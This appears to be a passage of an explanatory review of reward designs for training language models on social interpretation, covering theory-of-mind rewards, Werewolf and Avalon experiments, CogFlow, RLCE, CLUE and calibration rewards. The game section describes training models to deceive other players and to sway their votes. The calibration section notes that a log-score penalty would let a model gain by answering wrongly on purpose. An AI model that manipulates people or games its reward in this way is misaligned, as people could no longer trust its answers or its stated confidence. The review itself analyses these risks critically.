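*O* rewards a correct final answer. *S* is GPT-4o's score for whether the trace goes through the four stages in order, and *C* is a separately trained model's score for whether the content of each stage is sound. *F* rewards following the required format, *L* penalises repetition and traces that are too short or too long, and τ and the *w*s are weights. Since *F* and *L* multiply everything else, a correct answer after a very long, repetitive trace receives little reward. The weights on *S* and *C* grow during training, so the model first learns to answer correctly and is then pushed harder to do so through sound reasoning.

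The table shows average accuracy, as a percentage, on eight tests. It also gives the averages without SimpleToM, a test of whether models can use what a character knows to predict and judge the character's behaviour. (The averages are recalculated from the individual scores, and for the larger model they differ slightly from the published ones.)

| Model and tests | No extra training | Final answer only | All rewards |
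|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all eight | 58.2 | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, without SimpleToM | 58.8 | 59.6 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, all eight | 58.8 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without SimpleToM | 58.3 | 66.6 | 69.8 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, rewarding the final answer produced most of the improvement, and the other rewards added about three points. For the 4-billion-parameter model, nearly all the benefit of rewarding the final answer came from SimpleToM, where the model's score rose from 54.1% to 89.6%. It hardly improved on the other seven tests until the researchers added the remaining rewards. A small model may need more guidance about how to reach an answer, which would be consistent with the very short traces of Lu and colleagues' smallest models.

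Without the length reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's traces became about 250% longer. Its score fell from 62.8% to 52.6% on ToMBench-Hard and from 70.8% to 62.7% on HiToM. On TactfulToM, a test about white lies, the full method raised the score only from 46.6% to 50.8%, well below DeepSeek-R1's 69.7%.

The step rewards are also vulnerable to errors in the answer key. To train the model that supplies *C*, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the key's answer and asked it to write the four stages that lead to it. If the key is wrong, o3 is asked to write stages that support a wrong answer.

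The answer key may be wrong in the example Wu and colleagues use to introduce their method. Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her elderly mother prefers museums and historic districts. The question asks where Isabella is most likely to invite Ethan on a trip, and the key's answer is a museum tour. The trained 8-billion-parameter model gave the same answer, reasoning that Isabella might be trying to accommodate her mother. DeepSeek-R1 chose a rainforest trek, which was marked wrong. Yet nothing in the story suggests that the mother is coming or that Ethan shares her tastes, so the rainforest seems the better answer. A reward can only teach a model to agree with whoever wrote the key, and that person's judgement may be unusual on questions where one reading is only more likely than the others.

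### Games with hidden roles

Social deduction games are closer to real social life because players talk freely and try to deceive one another, but a program can still check the result. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. The others discuss who the wolves might be, vote to exile suspects, and win if they remove them. In Avalon, hidden evil players try to join teams and sabotage their missions.

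In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded a model only when its side won. They trained one player at a time while fixed models played the others. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Results in other games were similarly erratic or modest, though the model did fairly well throughout in Secret Hitler, a game in which players elect governments and pass policies.

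Winning depends on more than how well a player reasons. A player can identify every wolf and lose because nobody listens, or make a foolish accusation and win because an opponent blunders. Yet GRPO rewards or penalises everything the player said based on that one result.

The Assassin role in Avalon was an exception. If the evil side loses the missions, it can still win by having its Assassin correctly name Merlin, a player on the good side who knows who is evil. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to play only the Assassin, rewarding wins produced a clear and sustained improvement. The right-or-wrong reward worked because winning depended mainly on one judgement about another player, the final guess. For the same reason, the model often just agreed with the others during the missions, and its messages became much shorter.

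The researchers then designed rewards for two narrower skills. The first is *social reading*, in which the model states which side it thinks each player is on and earns a reward for being right. The game program stores every player's role, so it can check the guess at any point. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at telling the two sides apart in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. In Werewolf, its identification of the wolves improved much more on the third day than on the first, which suggests it had learned to use the evidence accumulating from votes and accusations.

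The second skill is *social influence*. In an Avalon experiment, the other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading a message from the trained model. The reward depended on whether the final vote matched the model's goal and on how many players had moved toward it. The share of final votes that matched the goal rose by 10.6 to 21.3 percentage points in five models. Persuading players to vote for a particular suspect in a version of Werewolf was harder, and the gains ranged from 2.1 to 28.7 points.

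Finally, they combined the two rewards in complete games, with one model controlling every player on a side. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player version, and from almost zero to 65–75% in Avalon. The nine-player model also won 72–96% of its games against nine different opponents. It is not known to have trained against most of them.

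Those are large gains, but the study doesn't isolate what the intermediate rewards contributed. The earlier runs, which rewarded only winning, trained a single player in changing roles, while the later runs trained a whole side together. Zhang and colleagues show no results from whole-side training with the win-only reward. They say that preliminary runs of that kind were unstable. The new reward also overlapped with winning, since it included a bonus for events such as exiling an opponent, which is how the good side wins at Werewolf.

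Blinded raters who read complete games gave the trained model's play an average overall score of 2.52 out of 5, compared with 1.43 for the original model's. They rated it only slightly more humanlike, at 2.00 compared with 1.64, and that difference could be due to chance. The study describes the raters as human participants, but it also mentions an "evaluator model family", so a language model may have supplied some of the ratings.

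Outside a game, influencing other people would be easier to reward than reading them correctly. A developer can see whether a message changed a vote, but needs the list of hidden roles to check what the model believed about the other players. An experiment with untrained models suggests that rewarding influence alone could hurt performance. Qwen3-4B, playing the good side in Werewolf, won 21% of its games with ordinary prompts. When Zhang and colleagues instructed it to plan how to influence the others, without first working out who the wolves were, it won 12%. When they instructed it to do both, it won 34%.

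## How can a model be trained to interpret when no answer can be checked?

To train a model on questions with no answer key, like the one about the cold supervisor, a developer has to reward something other than a correct answer. CogFlow, which Zhou and colleagues proposed as an alternative to logical reasoning in social situations, rewards responses that a judge prefers. More recent methods reward a model for fitting its interpretation to observable evidence or for stating accurate probabilities. All of these methods can improve a model's scores, but some still push it towards a single answer when the evidence supports several.

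### Six kinds of thought

CogFlow trains a model to reason in labelled steps. Zhou and colleagues based the six kinds of step largely on the work of Albert Bandura, a psychologist who studied how people learn from social situations and act in them:

- *Observation*: noticing events and other people's behaviour.
- *Attribution*: working out what caused them.
- *Motivation*: considering what someone expects to gain by acting.
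- *Regulation*: checking the reasoning so far and adjusting it to fit social goals.
- *Efficacy*: judging how far someone believes they can carry out an action.
- *Behaviour*: forming an intention to act.

The reasoning starts with an observation. After that the steps can come in any order, and the model can repeat or omit them.

In the paper's robotics-team example, Coach Evans is choosing the last member of the team, and the model has to predict how Carlos will react. It identifies the coach's smile at Aisha and attributes it to deference. It first predicts that Carlos will shrug slightly. A regulation step then corrects this, because Carlos is easygoing and would do something friendlier. The final prediction is that he will give Emma a small smile or nod.

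This is much easier to follow than DeepSeek-R1's long trace about the same scene. But the attribution is still a guess. The coach might be smiling to encourage Aisha, and a model that started from that explanation could have made the same prediction about Carlos. The labels show where the model interpreted the scene, which helps a reader question the interpretation, but they don't make it more reliable.

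### From Reddit posts to training data

DeepSeek-R1 did nearly all the work of producing the training data:

1. It turned anonymised Reddit posts about romance, family, friendship, work and strangers into short scenes, each with a question that calls for interpretation. The instructions allowed it to change the original story freely.
2. For each scene it wrote an observation, then chose which kinds of step could usefully come next. Each choice started a new branch, and the process continued along every branch until DeepSeek-R1 judged the reasoning complete. The result was a tree.
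3. It wrote a response for each complete path through the tree.
4. It ranked a pool of ten responses, including one it had written without the tree. It then took the response in the middle of the ranking, fixed its score at 5 out of 10, and scored the whole pool again in comparison with it.
5. It graded the paths whose responses had beaten its own direct response. The researchers kept those that it found coherent, good at explaining the social dynamics, and reasonable about what might happen next.

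Each scene produced an average of 3.6 usable paths of about four steps each. Six people with at least a master's degree inspected 500 random examples and approved 96.8% of them. The researchers then used SFT to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 3,661 paths from 1,000 scenes.

### The reward

For the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote six responses to each new scene, and GRPO compared them using this reward:

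*R* = *F* × (*P* + 0.05*D* + 0.1*L*)

*F* is 1 if the steps are in the right format and 0 otherwise. *P* is the preference term. A separate reward model, trained on the ranked responses, estimates the probability that the new response is better than three good reference responses.

*D* rewards diversity. For a path with *v* different kinds of step, it is

*D* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ᵥ) / *v*

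where each *p* is how often that kind of step occurs among the six attempts. Suppose all six attempts include observation and attribution, but only one includes efficacy. A path with just the two common kinds has a *D* of 0. The path with all three has a *D* of (0 + 0 + 1.79)/3, or 0.60, which adds 0.03 to its reward.

*L* discourages reasoning that is much shorter or longer than the reference paths. If those paths range from 200 to 400 tokens, *L* is about 0.98 at both ends of that range but falls to 0.5 at 100 and 600 tokens.

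*P* can range from 0 to 1, so it usually has the most influence on which attempts training reinforces. Only *P* depends on the response's content, and it measures whether the judge would like the response.

### Six steps, long traces or no reasoning

Zhou and colleagues tested the models on 500 new scenes by ranking each response in a pool of ten. First place scores 1 and last place scores 0. The table shows the average scores from two judges, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. "Preference reward" means reinforcement learning without the diversity and length terms.

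| Model | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Qwen3-32B as judge | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.50 | 414 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 621 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no reasoning, preference reward | 0.61 | 0.76 | none |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-R1's style of trace, preference reward | 0.53 | 0.71 | 955 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six kinds of step, preference reward | 0.60 | 0.75 | 237 |
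| Qwen2.5-7B, full CogFlow | 0.67 | 0.80 | 347 |

Full CogFlow scored highest with both judges. However, a Qwen model that learned to respond without reasoning did about as well as one that used the six kinds of labelled step with the same preference reward. Before reinforcement learning, the version without reasoning scored 0.31 with DeepSeek-R1 as judge, so most of its improvement came from learning to give responses that the judge rated highly. The labelled steps made more difference in Llama, where they raised the score from 0.50 to 0.56, and full CogFlow raised it to 0.58.

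Both extra terms in the reward seem useful. Without the length term, Llama's reasoning grew from 392 tokens to 726 and its score fell slightly. Without the diversity term, the models settled into a fixed sequence of observation, attribution and motivation.

The results partly support the claim that DeepSeek-R1's style of reasoning is poorly suited to these scenes. In Qwen, the version with reasoning traces in that style scored lower than the version with no reasoning, but in Llama it scored slightly higher. Length doesn't seem to be the main problem. Adding the length term to the Qwen version cut its traces from 955 tokens to 437, but DeepSeek-R1 still gave it 0.53.

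Six experts also compared responses from the Llama version of CogFlow with DeepSeek-R1's. They preferred CogFlow in 51.9% of scenes and DeepSeek-R1 in 47.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Matching DeepSeek-R1 is still a good result for a model with eight billion parameters. CogFlow had a clearer lead, 59.9% to 36.5%, over a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces with the length term.

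Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helps people. Annotators answered multiple-choice questions, read the reasoning behind the answer the experts preferred, and then answered again. Their answers improved more after reading CogFlow's steps than after reading DeepSeek-R1's trace. In a trial with 20 volunteers, hints based on CogFlow's steps improved people's answers, while hints based on DeepSeek-R1's traces made them slightly worse.

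In both studies, an answer counted as better if it agreed with the experts. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the volunteers' hints, was given the preferred answer and told to persuade the reader to reconsider without mentioning it. The trial therefore shows that the six steps make an explanation more persuasive, which would help when the explanation is right but do harm when it is wrong.

### What can a judge establish?

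Zhou and colleagues compared seven automatic judges with the experts. The best judge, DeepSeek-R1 with the two-stage ranking, agreed with the majority of the experts on 63.7% of pairs. The reward model, which produced the training signal, agreed on 58.6%. A judge that guessed would agree on about half, because the experts rarely declared a tie.

The experts also often disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.47 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If each response in a pair was equally likely to win, two experts would have agreed on about 73% of pairs. The automatic judges still fell well short of this human agreement.

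A judge this weak can still be useful for training. Suppose the reward model accepts 58.6% of the better responses and 41.4% of the worse ones. The difference, which Rad and colleagues call *J*, is 0.17. Because *J* is positive, GRPO should eventually favour the better responses. But "better" here means preferred by the experts, and the reward model's errors may not be random. If it tends to give higher scores to confident or elaborate explanations, GRPO will teach the model being trained to write them.

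Using one model at every stage makes such biases hard to detect. If DeepSeek-R1 tends to interpret smirks as malicious, it will write paths with that interpretation, rank them highly, and pass that bias on to the reward model. The test has the same weakness because DeepSeek-R1 is also one of the two judges. The experts' comparison is the best protection against this, and it showed a much smaller advantage for CogFlow than the automatic scores did. Qwen3-32B gave the Llama version of CogFlow 0.78 and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.66.

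Even perfect agreement with the experts wouldn't show that an interpretation was correct. DeepSeek-R1 invented many of the details in these scenes, so there may be no fact about what Carlos would do. The supervisor has a real reason for being cold, but a judge can't learn it from the employee's message. The judge can reject a response that blames a late report the employee never mentioned, because it invents a fact. But if one response suggests annoyance, another suggests tiredness, and both fit the message, the judge can only pick the one that seems more plausible. Experiments that Douven reviews suggest that people would often overrate the simpler explanation.

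A judge could at least indicate when people's preferences are likely to differ. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a distribution of human ratings instead of a single score. Its predictions split into multiple peaks more often for responses the raters disagreed about. A developer could treat such a split as a warning not to reinforce one response strongly over another.

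### Testing one interpretation against another

*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the general judgement of quality with narrower questions about evidence. Its method, RLCE, uses no human labels in training. Suppose a speaker in a video says "Nice job" and the model has to decide whether this is praise or sarcasm. A smile wouldn't help much, because it could accompany either. It would help more to know whether the speaker's tone matches the positive words.

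RLCE uses this idea to assign rewards in five steps:

1. The model gives several answers to a question, and the program merges those with the same meaning.
2. For each pair of different answers, a frozen copy of the original model writes tests. Some describe observable evidence that would favour the first answer over the second, and others describe evidence for the second over the first.
3. The frozen copy checks each test against the video or text. It can abstain if the material isn't sufficient.
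4. Each answer receives a score *V*, the share of the tests in its favour that pass minus the share of the tests against it that pass.
5. Every attempt that gave the answer with the highest *V* gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. If a tie remains after extra tests, nobody gets a reward.

If three of four tests for sarcasm pass and one of four tests for praise does, sarcasm has a *V* of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and praise has −0.5. *V* doesn't depend on how many attempts gave each answer, so a minority answer can win. The frozen copy writes new tests as the model's answers change during training.

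Ong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in this way on four sets of questions. The table shows its scores before and after training, and the best score among seven other methods that used no labels.

| Test | Before | RLCE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's intentions in videos (IntentQA) | 55.3 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| Sentiment in videos (MOSEI) | 64.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| Humour in videos (UR-FUNNY) | 63.1 | 69.5 | 65.0 |
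| Users' preferences in text (PrefEval) | 44.7 | 75.4 | 56.5 |

The small advantage on intentions could be due to chance. RLCE's largest gain is on PrefEval, where the evidence is most explicit. Users have often stated the relevant preference earlier in the conversation, so much of the task is to find it and take it into account.

Comparing answers in pairs scored 77.8% on PrefEval in a single training run, against 68.5% for testing each answer separately. Using several tests also helped. On sentiment and humour, where there were two possible labels, a verdict based on one test matched the human label in 54% and 56% of cases, and a verdict based on 12 tests matched it in 69% and 66%. Even with 12 tests, about a third of the verdicts disagreed with the human labels, but the signal was good enough to improve the model.

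RLCE has a weakness on ambiguous questions because its reward is the same whether the winning answer has a *V* of 0.5 or 0.05. The method measures how one-sided the evidence is, then discards that information. Except in an exact tie, it trains the model to choose one answer. Ong and colleagues reasonably assume that only one interpretation matches what the person really feels or intends, but the material may not reveal which one.

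The tests also compare only the answers the model has already produced. If no attempt mentions that the employee may be about to lose their job, no test will check for evidence of it. Ong and colleagues also warn that the method can entrench the original model's assumptions, because that model writes and judges the tests and no annotators correct it.

### Rewarding inferences that add something

*CLUE* (Wu, Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) also uses evidence, but it rewards the reasoning as well as the answer. In one example, a speaker responds to news of an extravagant gift with an exclamation that sounds angry on its own, but the same speaker used it playfully earlier in the conversation. The trained model connects the two uses and answers "surprise", while the original model answers "anger".

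The researchers first used SFT to teach Qwen3.5-9B to include exact quotations from a conversation in its reasoning. In the second stage, a larger model read each block of the reasoning and judged whether it made a new, relevant inference supported by quoted evidence. A program separately checked that the quotation appeared in the conversation. For example, working out how two speakers are related might earn credit, but repeating it later would not.

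If *H* blocks earn credit and the reasoning stays within a budget of 795 tokens, the basic reward for evidence is

*E* = 1 − exp(−*H*/3)

One inference gives 0.28, two give 0.49 and six give 0.86, so each extra inference adds less. Reasoning beyond the budget lowers *E*, but up to 200 tokens of genuine quotation don't count towards the budget. Later in training, correct answers with short, supported reasoning earn a bonus.

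*E* has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward. The weight for choosing the right label starts at 0.45 and rises to 0.80, and correct formatting earns a small reward. With these weights, an exactly correct label always earns more than an incorrect or incomplete one, however good the reasoning. CLUE therefore extends RLVR and still needs an answer key. It improves on a plain right-or-wrong reward by giving less to a model that reaches the right label without support.

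The researchers trained the model on 2,568 examples from Mandarin instant messages and tested it on eight tasks in Chinese, Japanese and English. The tasks covered emotions, the purpose of a remark, violations of social norms, and which of two speakers has more power. The average weighted F1, a score that penalizes both missed and false labels, was 55.4 for the original model and 56.8 after SFT. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct labels raised the average to 60.6, and CLUE reached 62.5 while using over 80% fewer reasoning tokens than the original model.

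CLUE beat the version with the plain reward on all eight tasks, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Like RLCE, CLUE is good evidence that attending to specific cues helps with social interpretation. But rewarding correct labels accounted for about twice as much of the improvement as rewarding the inferences. On one task, identifying the purpose of remarks in Chinese television dialogue, CLUE scored lower than the original model (47.4 against 52.4), mainly because SFT had reduced its performance.

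Two graduate students also judged short excerpts from the models' reasoning on 50 examples. 85% of CLUE's excerpts explained how specific parts of the conversation supported the answer, compared with 33% of the original model's. The students didn't compare CLUE with the plain-reward version, so the difference may come from SFT.

The automatic tests left out remarks that annotators had given a catch-all label such as "None", which covers emotions that are absent or unclear. The scores therefore don't measure whether CLUE can recognise when a conversation doesn't reveal what somebody feels.

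### Stating how likely an answer is

Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score, the squared-error penalty described earlier, from the usual reward for correctness. If *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A model that has a probability *p* of being right, and states that probability accurately, scores *p*² on average. In the example of the friend who says "Fine, do what you want", answering "annoyed" with 60% confidence scores an average of 0.36, and answering "doesn't mind" with 40% confidence scores 0.16. Answering "annoyed" with 100% confidence scores only 0.20.

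With a penalty based on the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasts, a model could do better by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a wrong answer given with 0% confidence would earn 0.

On the factual questions with missing paragraphs, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the combined reward. The combined reward lowered accuracy by less than one point. Ordinary training had widened the gap on the six other sets of questions, and the combined reward reduced it to 0.21.

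Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty reduced the gap only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had a gap of 0.09 even without the analysis. On subjects outside its training, however, it could still give high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

### Giving several answers at once

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give a set of different answers with a confidence for each, because a single answer with 60% confidence doesn't show what the other possibilities are. The reward is the number of correct answers in the set minus the average squared error of the confidences. In a medical example, the model gives tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

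A model that gave both readings of the friend's message would always include the one the checker chose. Its reward would therefore depend only on how confident it was in each reading, and confidences of 60% and 40% would give the highest average reward.

On medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses, a model trained to give three answers scored 0.77 on a measure of how many correct diagnoses it found. Three separate answers from a model trained to give one answer with a confidence scored 0.65. But the three-answer model's first answer was right in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. In another comparison, between two models trained without confidences, 30 answers from the one trained to give sets included about eight different diagnoses, while 30 from the other included about four. Training a model to give sets of answers therefore counters RLVR's tendency to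 narrow the range of answers it produces.

The method failed in one way on factual questions with missing paragraphs. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. It left no probability for an answer it hadn't thought of, which is an example of van Fraassen's "best of a bad lot" problem. A model that did the same with the supervisor could assign careful probabilities to annoyance, tiredness and pressure, and still leave none for the true reason.

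### Matching how people divide

When several people have interpreted the same text, a developer can reward a model for predicting how their interpretations were divided. Lu and colleagues, whose experiment with majority labels appeared earlier, used this approach for sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. Their full method adds a reward of 1 minus the gap between the model's stated probability and the share of annotators who chose that label. If 60% of annotators consider a remark sarcastic, stating 60% gives a reward of 1.0 and stating 90% gives 0.7. A second reward is based on comparing the model's explanation with a reference, and it gives more weight to possible reasons for disagreement when the annotators were divided. Lu and colleagues report that the method brought the models' confidence closer to people's views without making their labels less accurate.

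This reward requires the developer to know how people's answers split for each text. If the developer had only one randomly chosen person's answer, the absolute gap would be smallest on average at a stated probability of 100%, whereas the squared error would still be smallest on average at 60%.

Rewarding answers for their popularity is a worse approach. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tried this with survey questions, rewarding a model more for answers that more people in the relevant country had chosen. The model's accuracy at predicting individual answers rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the variety of its answers collapsed because always giving the most popular answer earned the most reward. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) proposes a reward for survey answers that balances accuracy on each person against matching the distribution of answers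 across a group.

Reinforcement learning may not be necessary when annotators' labels are available. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) trained models directly on the full spread of labels for images and text. This reduced the difference between the models' predictions and the annotators' labels by an average of 32% compared with training on a single label, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

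### Which rewards have researchers tested on social questions?

| Method | What earns a reward | Human answers needed? | Tested on social questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogFlow | A response that a trained judge prefers | No | Yes, on scenes based on Reddit posts |
| RLCE | The answer with the most support from evidence tests | No | Yes, on sentiment, humour, intentions and preferences |
| CLUE | A correct label and new, supported inferences | Yes | Yes, on emotions, remarks, norms and power |
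| Damani and colleagues | A correct answer and accurate confidence | Yes | No |
| Puri and colleagues | Several correct answers with accurate confidences | Yes | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Confidence that matches the annotators' split | Yes, from several people per text | Yes, on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness |

The method that gives several answers with probabilities is closest to what the employee needs, but Puri and colleagues tested it on diagnoses, factual questions and code. To use it for questions about motives, a developer could ask many people which explanations of the supervisor's behaviour they find plausible and reward the model for including those explanations. That would probably produce more varied answers than CogFlow or RLCE, which both reward the best response or interpretation, but it wouldn't show whether the probabilities were right. To check them, the developer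 would need cases where someone later learned the real reason, for instance because the supervisor explained it. Even then, people who explain their reasons may differ from those who keep them private.
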